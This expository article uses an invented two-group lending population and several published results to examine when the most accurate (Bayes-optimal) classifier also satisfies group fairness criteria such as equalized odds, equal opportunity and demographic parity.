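# When the most accurate classifier is also fair between groups

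## The most accurate classifier and the measures of group fairness

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes using information about them. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, and courts use them to estimate the risk of rearrest. Researchers measure group fairness by comparing how a classifier treats demographic groups, such as what share of each group it accepts or how many qualified people it rejects. The classifier with the fewest possible errors can be very unequal by these measures, but on some populations it also treats groups equally.

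Suppose a lender has applicants from two groups, blue and green, and wants to lend to everyone who will repay and nobody else. The lender sees each applicant's group, A, and features, X, which in this example are only a credit band (low, middle or high). The label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Here is an invented population of 1,800 applicants.

| Credit band | Blue, repay | Blue, default | Blue score | Green, repay | Green, default | Green score |
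|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 300 | 0.14 | 30 | 300 | 0.09 |
| Middle | 200 | 150 | 0.57 | 120 | 150 | 0.44 |
| High | 250 | 50 | 0.83 | 150 | 50 | 0.75 |
| All | 500 | 500 | | 300 | 500 | |

The score, η(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, A = a), is the true probability that a person with features x in group a has a positive label. For a blue applicant in the middle band, it is 200/350, or 0.57. The base rate π is the share of a group whose true label is positive, which is 0.5 for blue and 300/800 = 0.375 for green. A class-conditional density is the distribution of the features among people in one group who share a label. With three bands, it is three proportions. In both groups, 10% of repayers are in the low band, 40% in the middle and 50% in the high band, while the proportions for defaulters are 60%, 30% and 10%. The two groups therefore differ only in their base rate. This construction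 comes from *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017), which turns a made-up table of women on parole into a table of men by doubling one row of counts.

These counts describe the whole population, not a sample. A real lender has only records of past loans and must estimate the score from them. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, sets this difficulty aside because the main fairness problems remain even with the optimal predictor. Setting it aside makes sense here too, because any inequality found below then cannot come from too little data or a badly trained model. The set-up also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. This assumption can fail, as when a school predicts that a student will drop out and then intervenes to prevent it.

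### The rule with the fewest errors

For people with the same features and group, the lender's error rate is 1 − η, the share who default, if it accepts everyone, and η if it rejects everyone. The lender therefore minimises the error by choosing the more likely label, which means accepting when η is at least one half. The choice for each combination of features and group is independent of the others, so minimising the error for each one also minimises the total. This rule is the Bayes-optimal classifier. When η is exactly one half, either choice is equally good, so *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) describes a family of optimal rules that differ only in how they treat ties.

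In the example, the lender accepts blue applicants from the middle and high bands but green applicants only from the high band. This rule misclassifies the applicants with the minority label in each cell, who number 250 among the blue applicants and 200 among the green, or 25% of all applicants. No rule based on this information can have a lower error rate. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, write this minimum, the Bayes error, as the population average of min(η, 1 − η).

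A second form of the rule separates what the features reveal from what the base rate contributes. Write p₁(x) for the class-conditional density among a group's positives and p₀(x) for the density among its negatives. By Bayes' theorem,

η = π p₁(x) / [π p₁(x) + (1 − π) p₀(x)].

This is at least one half exactly when π p₁(x) ≥ (1 − π) p₀(x), and so the lender accepts when

p₁(x) / p₀(x) ≥ (1 − π) / π.

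The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common the features are among repayers than among defaulters. Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) prove the same statement in logarithms for each group in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*. For the middle band, the ratio is 40/30, or 1.33, in both groups. The threshold on the right side is 1 for blue applicants and 1.67 for green ones, so the ratio exceeds the threshold only for blue applicants.

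The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Let r be the cost of accepting a defaulter divided by the cost of rejecting a repayer. Accepting then has expected cost r(1 − η) and rejecting η, so the cutoff on the score moves from one half to r/(1 + r), and the threshold for the likelihood ratio becomes r(1 − π)/π. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) considers a lender who profits only when at least 82% of borrowers do not default. For this lender, a bad loan costs 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a missed good one, so the formula gives a cutoff of 0.82. In the table above, only high-band blue applicants, whose score is 0.83, clear that cutoff, so no green applicant gets a loan.

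Mitchell and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that adding up errors or costs like this assumes each decision is separate from the others, though refusing one member of a family a loan may affect whether another can repay. It also assumes that the same mistake harms everyone equally, so a refused loan for an education and a refused loan of the same size for a holiday home each count as one error.

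### Rules that use the group and rules that ignore it

The rule derived above is group-aware, meaning that it takes A as an input, and it treats middle-band applicants from the two groups differently. A group-blind rule may use only X. The same argument gives the best group-blind rule if we replace η with the pooled score P(Y = 1 | X = x). In the middle band, 320 of 620 applicants (52%) repay, so this rule accepts everyone in the middle and high bands. It makes 480 errors, compared with 450 for the group-aware rule. The best group-aware rule is never less accurate than the best group-blind rule, because a group-aware rule can ignore A.

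Which kind a decision maker can use often depends on the law. Hardt and Recht (2021) explain in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that, in the United States, the doctrine of disparate treatment concerns the use of group membership with the intention to discriminate, while disparate impact concerns unjustified harm that may be indirect.

A model trained without the group attribute A may still infer it, however, because many features correlate slightly with group membership, and enough of them together can identify the group with high accuracy. *Classification* gives the example of a browsing history, in which each visited site is only a slight clue to a person's gender. With features that rich, the difference between rules that use A and rules that don't nearly vanishes, but it remains when the only feature is a credit band.

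### The measures on one population

Fairness measures for classifiers mostly come from two rates. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives whom the rule accepts, here the share of repayers who get a loan. The false positive rate is the share of actual negatives whom it accepts. (Some authors, Berk and colleagues among them, code the bad outcome as the positive one, which swaps the meaning of the two kinds of error.)

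Loosening the cutoff on the score raises both the false and true positive rates, and the resulting pairs form the ROC curve. For blue applicants, the pairs run from (0%, 0%), where nobody gets a loan, through (10%, 50%) for the high band alone and (40%, 90%) for the top two bands, to (100%, 100%). Green applicants have the same pairs because the class-conditional densities match. Hardt and Recht present the classical Neyman-Pearson lemma: for continuous densities, no rule has a higher true positive rate than a cutoff on the likelihood ratio with the same false positive rate.

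Four criteria of group fairness follow.

- Equalized odds holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same in every group.
- Equal opportunity asks for equal true positive rates only.
- Demographic parity holds when every group has the same share of people accepted.
- Equal group error rates means that the share of wrong decisions, of either kind, is the same in every group.

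| | Group-aware optimum, blue | Group-aware optimum, green | Group-blind optimum, blue | Group-blind optimum, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Share accepted | 65% | 25% | 65% | 58.75% |
| Error rate | 25% | 25% | 25% | 28.75% |

The group-aware rule, which is the most accurate, is wrong about exactly a quarter of each group, so it is perfectly fair when measured by equal group error rates. But it refuses one in ten of the blue applicants who would have repaid and half of the green applicants who would have repaid. Its blue errors are 200 bad loans granted and 50 good loans refused, while its green errors are 50 bad loans granted and 150 good loans refused. An overall error rate combines these two kinds of error, which is why *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) advises against using it where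 one kind does far more harm than the other. Its example is predicting child maltreatment, where overlooking a child at risk is worse than investigating a family without cause.

The group-blind rule, by contrast, satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but neither of the other two criteria. A group's error rate is π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR, where π is its base rate and TPR and FPR are its true and false positive rates. If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different base rates, their error rates differ unless 1 − TPR equals FPR. In the parole tables of Berk and colleagues, both of these quantities are 40%, so the overall error rate is 40% for both men and women despite their different base rates.

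Ignoring the group satisfies equalized odds here because the credit bands have the same distribution among blue and green repayers, and the same distribution among blue and green defaulters. It doesn't always do so. Hardt and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and found that, under a single cutoff, black people who would not default were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people who would not default.

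Other measures start from the decision and count how often it turned out right. In the public argument over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, each side relied on a different kind of measure. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica showed that among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that among defendants with that label, about the same proportion of each race were later rearrested.

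### Why Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equalized odds

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in 2016. They formally define equalized odds as independence between the prediction and the group, given the true outcome. For two labels and two groups, this is equivalent to both groups having the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" argues against demographic parity, then a common standard. Drawing on earlier work by Dwork and colleagues, it objects that demographic parity can forbid a perfect prediction. A lender who knew for certain who would repay would accept 50% of the blue applicants and 37.5% of the green ones, which violates demographic parity even though every decision is correct. The same lender automatically satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive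 rate of zero in each group. Equalized odds also gets easier to reach as prediction improves, so work on accuracy also helps with fairness. The paper further argues that demographic parity does not ensure fairness, because a lender can meet it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. This can happen without malice if the lender has little data on one group.

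Another reason is the use of group membership as evidence. Under equalized odds, a decision may depend on group membership only through the true outcome. The group-aware optimum above violates this condition because it rejects 120 green repayers in the middle band whom it would have accepted if they were blue, on the grounds that other green applicants default more often.

The choice of fairness measure also affects who loses out when predictions are uncertain. A lender that maximises profit may not find it worthwhile to learn to assess a small group, so creditworthy members of that group are refused loans. Equalized odds limits the lender's overall performance to what it can achieve on the group it predicts worst. The lender therefore loses profit and has a reason to collect better features and more data on that group. Equal opportunity creates a similar but milder incentive. This argument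 is good when better information is available to collect, but otherwise the lender's costs rise and its predictions don't improve.

Hardt and colleagues also write that equalized odds makes accuracy equally high in all groups. This is true for repayers and defaulters considered separately, but not for overall accuracy when base rates differ, as in the group-blind columns (25% and 28.75%).

An auditor can check either criterion without seeing the model, using only the decision about each person, their group and their outcome. Hardt and colleagues show the limits of this approach by constructing two situations that no test based on those facts can tell apart. In one, the best score relies on group membership itself, and in the other it relies only on something like income. They therefore treat a violation as grounds for closer scrutiny, not as proof of unfairness. They also insist on a reliable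 outcome variable, since the record of who defaulted may itself be biased.

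## Testing whether the most accurate classifier is fair

The lender's most accurate group-aware rule violates equalized odds, so no group-aware rule for that population can satisfy equalized odds and also have the lowest error rate. This is because any rule with the lowest possible error rate is a Bayes-optimal classifier, and there is only one such classifier when no score is exactly one half. The test is to compare that classifier's true and false positive rates across groups. If they match, the most accurate rule is already fair; otherwise, every fair rule makes more errors. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, prove a similar result for demographic parity with some tolerance. If the most accurate classifier keeps the difference in acceptance rates within the tolerance, it is also the most accurate fair classifier.

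### The equations

For a rule that accepts when η is at least one half, the rates in group a are

TPRₐ = E[η · 1(η ≥ ½) | A = a] / πₐ

FPRₐ = E[(1 − η) · 1(η ≥ ½) | A = a] / (1 − πₐ)

Sₐ = P(η ≥ ½ | A = a).

Here E[· | A = a] is the average over the group, 1(η ≥ ½) is 1 for people the rule accepts and 0 otherwise, and S is the share of the group that the rule accepts. The numerator of the true positive rate is the share of the group that is both truly positive and accepted. For the blue applicants it is 0.35 × 0.57 + 0.30 × 0.83 = 0.45, and dividing by the base rate of 0.5 gives the 90% in the earlier table. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2021) proves the same formula for rules that accept people with some probability.

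The criteria for the blue and green groups are then:

- Equalized odds: TPR_blue = TPR_green and FPR_blue = FPR_green.
- Equal opportunity: TPR_blue = TPR_green.
- Demographic parity: S_blue = S_green.

Equalized odds requires two numbers to match between groups, while the other fairness criteria require one. These numbers depend only on each group's score distribution, so a lender who knows those distributions can run the test without using the features again.

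The share of a group accepted is S = π TPR + (1 − π)FPR, where π is the group's base rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) uses this to show that, under equalized odds, the gap in acceptance between two groups equals the gap in their base rates times TPR − FPR. For example, the lender's group-blind rule has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 40%, and the base rates differ by 12.5 percentage points, so the shares accepted differ by 0.5 × 12.5 = 6.25 points. If the base rates differ, a rule can satisfy both equalized odds and demographic parity only if it accepts defaulters at the same rate as repayers (TPR = FPR). *The Pokémon Theorem* also proves that such a rule makes at least as many errors as the better of accepting everyone and rejecting everyone.

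The test also works for group-blind rules, with the pooled score in place of η, but it can give a different answer. The lender's best group-blind rule satisfies equalized odds, while its best group-aware rule doesn't. The lender therefore has to settle which inputs it may use before asking whether accuracy and fairness are compatible.

A population can also pass the test trivially. Suppose a bad loan costs so much that the lender requires a score of at least 0.85. The highest score in the table is 0.83, so the best rule rejects everyone, which satisfies all three criteria.

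### Scores of exactly one half

Both decisions are equally accurate for applicants whose score is exactly one half, so maximum accuracy is compatible with fairness if at least one way of deciding their cases passes the fairness test.

Suppose 30 more green applicants in the middle band would repay, so that the band has 150 repayers and 150 defaulters. If the lender refuses the whole band, the green true positive rate is 150/330, or 45%. If it accepts the whole band, the rate is 300/330, or 91%. The blue rate is 90%, which the lender can match exactly by accepting a random 98% of the band. Equal opportunity therefore doesn't reduce accuracy here. The lender still can't quite achieve equalized odds, because the same lottery gives a false positive rate of 39.4% for green applicants and 40% for blue ones. It can't achieve demographic parity either, because even accepting the whole band admits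 only 60% of green applicants, compared with 65% of blue ones.

### The best point on each group's ROC curve

Hardt and colleagues plot each group's false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis, so a classifier has one point for each group. Equalized odds holds when the points coincide, and equal opportunity holds when they are at the same height. Demographic parity is harder to see on this plot because the share of each group accepted also depends on the group's base rate.

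A group-aware rule can choose a point for each group separately, and the most accurate one minimises π(1 − TPR) + (1 − π)FPR in each. If the false positive rate rises by a small amount d, the lender makes (1 − π)d more errors per applicant, and the true positive rate has to rise by d(1 − π)/π to cancel them. Points with the same error rate therefore lie on a straight line with slope (1 − π)/π. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls such lines iso-performance lines. The further a line is towards the upper left, the fewer the errors, so the best point is where the last of these lines still touches the ROC curve. If the curve is smooth, its own slope there is

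(1 − π) / π.

This is equivalent to the earlier threshold on the likelihood ratio, because the slope of the ROC curve at any cutoff is the likelihood ratio of applicants at that cutoff. *ROC Curves and AUC* shows that the slope becomes r(1 − π)/π when a bad loan costs r times as much as a missed good one.

Not every cutoff in use is the most accurate one. *Decision curve analysis revisited*, a paper on medical tests, also marks the point that maximises the Youden index, the vertical distance between the ROC curve and the diagonal. On a smooth curve, the slope at that point is 1, so it is the most accurate point only if the base rate is one half. Auditing a classifier with a less accurate cutoff would not show whether the most accurate classifier is fair.

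Two groups with the same smooth curve but different base rates have different best points. In one population that Hardt and colleagues construct, the useful feature has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, centred on 1 for positives and on −1 for negatives. The base rates are about 88% and 12%. The best rule accepts people whose feature value is above −1 in the first group and above 1 in the second. The true positive rates are then 98% and 50%, and the false positive rates are 50% and 2%. Because the feature is equally informative in both groups, these differences come entirely from the base rates.

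The lender's curve is made of three straight pieces, with slopes of 5, 1.33 and 0.17, and its corners make equalized odds easier to satisfy than a smooth bend would. Any line with a slope between 0.17 and 1.33 touches the curve at the same corner, (40%, 90%), so every group with this curve and a base rate between 43% and 86% has the same best point. The green base rate is 37.5%, just outside that range. If it were 45%, the most accurate rule would accept the middle and high bands in both groups and satisfy equalized odds, even though the blue base rate is 50%. When features are coarse, small differences in base rates may not change which rule is most accurate.

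The points can also coincide when both the base rates and the curves differ. Suppose each applicant has a risk number between 0 and 1, where lower is safer, and defaulters in both groups are spread evenly over that range. Accepting everyone below x then gives a false positive rate of x. Suppose the true positive rate is √x for blue applicants and 3x/(1 + 2x) for green ones. Both curves pass through the point (25%, 50%), where the blue slope is 1 and the green slope is 4/3. If the base rates are 1/2 for blue and 3/7 for green, these are the slopes that the best rule requires. The best rule therefore accepts everyone below 0.25 in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds.

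According to *Classification*, an optimal predictor generally has unequal error rates when base rates differ. This example is an exception, but changing the costs can break it. If a bad loan costs twice as much as a missed good one, the required slopes double. The best blue point moves to (6%, 25%) and the best green point to (3%, 9%), so equalized odds fails. An ideal distribution must meet the fairness criterion at every cost ratio, and Sharma and colleagues prove that, for equal opportunity with a single normally distributed feature, this requires equal base rates.

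The most accurate classifier is more likely to satisfy equal opportunity by coincidence than equalized odds. If the green curve is smooth and steadily flattens, it has one point at the same height as the best blue point, and some green base rate makes that point the best one for the green group. The most accurate classifier can satisfy equalized odds only if the best blue point lies on the green curve. If blue applicants are harder to predict, so that the blue curve lies below the green one throughout, the two best points differ at every green base rate.

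### Labels that the features determine

When the features and group determine the label, every score is 0 or 1. The most accurate classifier then predicts every label correctly, a case Hardt and colleagues discuss. This classifier always satisfies equalized odds, but it satisfies demographic parity only if the two groups have equal base rates. This is true no matter how the features are distributed in each group.

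Group-blind rules need the stronger assumption that the features alone determine the label. If borrowers with the same features repay in one group and default in the other, only a group-aware rule can be perfect.

Nearly certain labels give only a weak guarantee of fairness between groups. If a rule misclassifies a share ε of a group whose base rate is π, it can miss at most ε/π of the group's positives. With an error rate of 2% and a base rate of 10%, it can miss up to 20% of them. A rule that is 98% accurate in both groups can therefore accept every qualified person in one group and only four in five in the other.

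Most decisions about people involve uncertainty. Pinzón and colleagues give several reasons: the features may hold too little information, the records may contain errors, and identical people may have to get different outcomes, as when two identical candidates apply for a single job.

### What uncertain labels change

When labels are uncertain, the most accurate rule can fail equal opportunity as badly as possible. Pinzón and colleagues prove this with a family of populations in which everyone in group 0 has a score somewhat below one half and everyone in group 1 somewhat above it. If the scores are 0.49 and 0.51, the most accurate rule rejects all of group 0 and accepts all of group 1, so the true positive rates are 0% and 100% even though the two groups hardly differ.

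Replacing the sharp cutoff with a lottery brings the true positive rates much closer but doesn't make them equal. If the decision maker accepts each person with a probability equal to their score, the rates are 49% and 51%. The paper remarks that these populations have an evident disparity built in, which may be why fairness and accuracy conflict there.

The gap in true positive rates is a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost by making the classifier fair. If the two groups are the same size, the most accurate rule is right 51% of the time and accepting everyone is right 50% of the time. Accepting everyone satisfies equal opportunity, so closing a gap of 100 points lowers accuracy by one point.

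Accepting everyone and rejecting everyone always satisfy equal opportunity, because they treat all people alike. Pinzón and colleagues call the accuracy of the better of these two rules the trivial accuracy, and a useful classifier should beat it. They prove that for practically any set of possible feature values with at least two members, there is a population on which every rule that satisfies equal opportunity has at most trivial accuracy, even though more accurate rules exist. Unlike similar impossibility results by Cummings and colleagues and by Agarwal, their theorem doesn't require differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data.

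Their Example 1 has one feature with two values, and its proportions correspond to the following 160 people.

| Group | Feature x | People | Truly positive | Truly negative | Score | Most accurate decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 27 | 33 | 0.45 | Reject |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | Accept |
| 1 | 1 | 40 | 32 | 8 | 0.80 | Accept |

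The Bayes-optimal classifier rejects only the 60 people in the first row. It classifies 33 + 15 + 30 + 32 = 110 people correctly, an accuracy of 68.75%. In group 0 it accepts 15 of the 42 positives, a true positive rate of 0.36. In group 1 it accepts all 62 positives. Accepting everyone would classify only the 104 positives correctly, an accuracy of 65%.

We can see why no fair rule does better than 65% by starting with a rule that accepts everyone and checking whether rejecting people would raise its accuracy. Rejecting the first row gains 33 correct decisions and loses 27, a net gain of 6. Rejecting the second, third or fourth row gives a net loss of 10, 20 or 24 correct decisions, respectively. Only rejections in group 0 raise accuracy, but equal opportunity requires the rule to reject the same share of positives in group 1.

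Let that share be ρ. In group 0, the rule has to reject 42ρ positives. Rejecting positives in the first row gains the most, a net 6/27 each, so the total gain is at most 9.3ρ. In group 1, the rule has to reject 62ρ positives. Rejecting positives in the third row loses the least, a net 20/30 each, so the total loss is at least 41.3ρ. For any ρ above zero, the loss is more than four times the gain, so the best value of ρ is zero. Each row contains some positives, so ρ can be zero only if the rule accepts everyone.

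Requiring equal opportunity lowers accuracy by only 3.75 points in this example, or 6 more errors among 160 people. But the resulting rule ignores the features entirely and accepts all 56 negatives, compared with 23 under the most accurate rule. The small drop in accuracy doesn't show how much worse this rule is for a decision maker who considers wrong acceptances serious errors.

The proof of the general theorem relies on the same imbalance. Everyone in group 1 has a score above one half, while group 0 has people above and below it. In one population that the paper's algorithm generates, 13% of all people belong to a part of group 0 with an average score of 0.27. Rejecting them would be 5.9 points more accurate than accepting everyone, but it would also reject 30% of group 0's positives. Rejecting 30% of group 1 to match would lower accuracy by 18.3 points, mainly because group 1 makes up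 77% of the population.

### When equal opportunity leaves room for a useful rule

Pinzón and colleagues also show that this outcome cannot occur if each group contains some people with scores above one half and some with scores below it. In that case, at least one rule satisfies equal opportunity and beats both constant rules.

The proof builds such a rule by starting from the better constant rule. If that rule is to reject everyone, the decision maker accepts a small random share of the people with scores above one half in each group. Each acceptance improves the expected accuracy, and the decision maker can choose the two shares so that the true positive rates match. If accepting everyone is better, the decision maker instead rejects a small share of the people with scores below one half in each group. This second construction is impossible in Example 1, where nobody in group 1 has a score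 below one half.

The condition guarantees that some fair rule is more accurate than a constant one, perhaps only slightly, but not that the most accurate rule is fair. The lender's population satisfies the condition because both groups have scores above and below one half, yet the most accurate rule has true positive rates of 90% for one group and 50% for the other. The best group-blind rule satisfies equal opportunity in this population and classifies 73.3% of applicants correctly, compared with 55.6% for rejecting everyone and 75% for the group-aware optimum.

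The condition is also not necessary. Suppose that all 60 people in the first row of Example 1 are truly negative and so have a score of 0. Group 1 still has nobody with a score below one half, so the condition still fails. But rejecting the first row now rejects no positives, so the most accurate rule has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups and satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It is right about 137 of the 160 people, while the better of the two constant rules is right about 83. It still violates equalized odds, because it accepts 5 of the 65 negatives in group 0 and all 18 in group 1. The journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity* (Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues, 2024), characterises the populations on which equal opportunity and better-than-constant accuracy are compatible.

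## When the feature distributions of the groups must be equal

Whether two groups need the same distribution of features depends on how many rules have to be fair. A lender may care about only one rule, the most accurate one at its present ratio of error costs. It may want the best rule to stay fair if that ratio changes, for example because bad loans become harder to recover. Or it may be passing its data to people it doesn't trust, and want every rule they could build from the features to be fair. For equalized odds, the requirements are:

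- One best rule is fair if its true and false positive rates match between groups.
- The best rule is fair at every cost ratio if, among people with the same label, the score has the same distribution in both groups.
- Every classifier on the features is fair if, among people with the same label, the features themselves have the same distribution in both groups. In other words, the class-conditional densities must be equal.

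Each of these conditions is also necessary, and only the one for every classifier involves equal feature distributions.

### One best rule

A single rule can be fair even when the two groups have almost no feature values in common. Suppose the lender sees one number for each applicant, and half of each group would repay. Among blue applicants, the number has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for defaulters and 2 for repayers. Among green applicants, the centres are 5 and 7.

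For a blue applicant with number x, the likelihood ratio is e^(2x − 2). With a base rate of one half, the lender accepts when this ratio is at least 1, which means x ≥ 1. For a green applicant the ratio is e^(2x − 12), so the cutoff is x = 6. Each group's cutoff lies one standard deviation below the repayers' centre and one above the defaulters' centre. Both groups therefore have a true positive rate of 0.841 and a false positive rate of 0.159, so the most accurate group-aware rule satisfies equalized odds exactly.

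The feature distributions of the two groups barely overlap. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It is 0.988 between blue and green repayers, and also between blue and green defaulters. The most accurate rule can therefore be fair without equal class-conditional densities.

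The lender does need to know each applicant's group. If the groups are the same size, the best group-blind rule accepts applicants with numbers between about 1 and 3.5 or above about 6, because repayers outnumber defaulters in those ranges of the pooled population. The true positive rates are 77% for blue applicants and 84% for green ones, and the false positive rates are 16% and 23%. Ignoring the group therefore makes the best rule violate equalized odds here, although it made the best rule satisfy it in the lender's original population of credit bands.

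### The best rule at every cost ratio

As the cost ratio r ranges over all positive numbers, the best cutoff on the score, r/(1 + r), takes every value between 0 and 1. If the best rule satisfies equalized odds for every r, then for every cutoff t, the share of repayers with a score of at least t is the same in both groups, and so is the share of defaulters. These shares determine the whole distribution of the score among repayers and among defaulters, so both distributions must be the same in the two groups.

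Conversely, if a score satisfies equalized odds, any decision that uses only the score does too (Benger and Ligett, 2026, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*).

This condition concerns scores, so the groups' feature distributions can differ. In the example with normal distributions, a blue applicant with the number x has the same score as a green applicant with x + 5. The score distributions match, so the best group-aware rule is fair at every cost ratio. More generally, replacing one group's feature values with new ones leaves its scores unchanged, as long as different values get different replacements.

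Matching score distributions do restrict the base rates. The true score is calibrated within each group, meaning that among the people in a group with score s, a share s are truly positive. Suppose that in both groups, 20% of repayers and 10% of defaulters have a score of 0.8. At that score, repayers have to outnumber defaulters by four to one. In a group with base rate π, the repayers with this score make up 0.2π of the group and the defaulters 0.1(1 − π), so

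0.2π = 4 × 0.1(1 − π).

The only solution is π = 2/3, so both groups must have that base rate.

The general argument has the same form. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) be the densities of the score among positives and among negatives, which are the same in both groups. Calibration requires πf₁(s) / [(1 − π)f₀(s)] = s/(1 − s), and therefore

π/(1 − π) = s f₀(s) / [(1 − s) f₁(s)].

Nothing on the right depends on the group, so the base rates must be equal unless every score is 0 or 1, in which case prediction is perfect.

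*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a stronger theorem from weaker assumptions. The theorem covers any method of scoring people, including randomized ones, that meets three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, positives have the same average score in both groups, and so do negatives.

Call these averages m₁ for positives and m₀ for negatives. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so π = πm₁ + (1 − π)m₀, or

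π(1 − m₁) = (1 − π)m₀.

If m₁ is below 1, dividing gives π/(1 − π) = m₀/(1 − m₁), which is the same for both groups. If m₁ is 1, every positive has a score of 1 and m₀ must be 0, so prediction is perfect. The three conditions are therefore compatible only with equal base rates or perfect prediction. Fairness at every cost ratio requires whole distributions to match, and therefore their averages, so the theorem applies to it.

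The lender's population of credit bands violates both conditions on averages. The average score is 0.66 for blue repayers and 0.56 for green repayers, and 0.34 for blue defaulters and 0.26 for green defaulters. The green group's lower base rate reduces the scores of both its repayers and its defaulters.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if a method comes close to meeting all three conditions, the groups' base rates must be nearly equal or its predictions nearly perfect.

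The true score can be distributed differently in two groups even when their base rates are equal. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would then satisfy the three conditions of Kleinberg and colleagues, but it would not help predict who will repay. The most accurate rule uses the true score, which may predict repayment better in one group than in the other. If the green centres in the normal example were 5 and 6 instead of 5 and 7, the best rule would have a true positive rate of 0.691 for green applicants and 0.841 for blue ones.

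Two independence conditions explain why base rates must match. Equalized odds at every cutoff makes the group independent of the score given the label, and calibration makes the group independent of the label given the score. In lecture slides, Shah gives the intuition that together these conditions make the group independent of the score and label jointly, and so of the label alone.

This step also requires full support, which means that every combination of label, group and score must occur. Benger and Ligett state this condition in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*. Perfect prediction violates it, because no defaulter then has the same score as a repayer.

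They also report limited exceptions beyond equal base rates and perfect prediction. An exception is easy to construct with three labels. Suppose borrowers repay on time, repay late or default, and the features identify defaulters with certainty but reveal nothing about which of the others will repay late. If both groups have the same ratio of late to punctual repayers, the predictions satisfy both independence conditions even when one group has a higher default rate. With two labels, the argument from calibration rules out such exceptions.

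### Why one rule has more freedom than the score

In the earlier example, where the ROC curves cross at (25%, 50%), the best rule satisfies equalized odds even though the groups' base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. This may seem to conflict with a well-known result about yes-or-no decisions.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studies the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a positive prediction who are truly positive. By counting the four possible combinations of prediction and outcome, she obtains

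FPR = [π/(1 − π)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their true and false positive rates cannot both be equal unless the rule produces no false positives or no true positives.

Chouldechova applies this to COMPAS scores for 3,696 black and 2,454 white defendants in Broward County. The positive outcome is reoffending within two years, which 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants did. With these base rates, the equation implies that at any cutoff where the PPVs are equal, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate is 1.63 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. In the data, the two groups have approximately equal PPVs at cutoffs of 4 or higher, and their error rates differ throughout the range of cutoffs.

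When base rates differ, this equation rules out equalized odds for the lender's best rule only if the groups have equal PPVs. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, by Benger and Ligett, stresses that a single cutoff usually leads to unequal PPVs even when the score is the true probability, because the people above the cutoff have a different mix of scores in each group. In the example with crossing ROC curves, the best rule has equal error rates but PPVs of 67% for blue applicants and 60% for green ones. If the best rule must be fair at every cost ratio, the PPVs can't differ in this way, because calibration applies at each value of the score.

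Requiring equal opportunity alone at every cost ratio is less restrictive than requiring equalized odds. Because the scores are calibrated, there are 1/s people with score s for every repayer with that score. So if repayers have the same score distribution in both groups, everyone with a score above zero does too, and the base rates can differ only if some people have a score of exactly zero. For example, if two groups are identical and 200 applicants who are certain to default join the green group, the green base rate falls. But the best rule rejects the new applicants at every cost ratio, so the true positive rates stay equal.

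### Ideal distributions

Sharma and colleagues call a population an ideal distribution if, for every choice of error costs, the group-aware rule with the lowest expected cost satisfies a fairness criterion exactly. Someone who prepares data for others often doesn't know which costs those users will choose, so a guarantee for only one cutoff would help little. Sharma and colleagues also consider requiring every downstream classifier to be fair, but reject this as absurd because the groups would have to be nearly identical.

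For a single normally distributed feature, the paper gives conditions that an analyst can check from a few numbers. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of the feature among a group's positives, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities among its negatives. The paper's Proposition 3.3 states that the population is ideal for equal opportunity if and only if the following are the same in both groups:

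- the difference in means, (μ₀ − μ₁)/σ₁;
- the ratio of standard deviations, σ₁/σ₀;
- the odds of a positive label, π/(1 − π).

Sharma and colleagues define equal opportunity as equal rates of correct decisions across groups for each label. With two labels, their criterion is the same as equalized odds.

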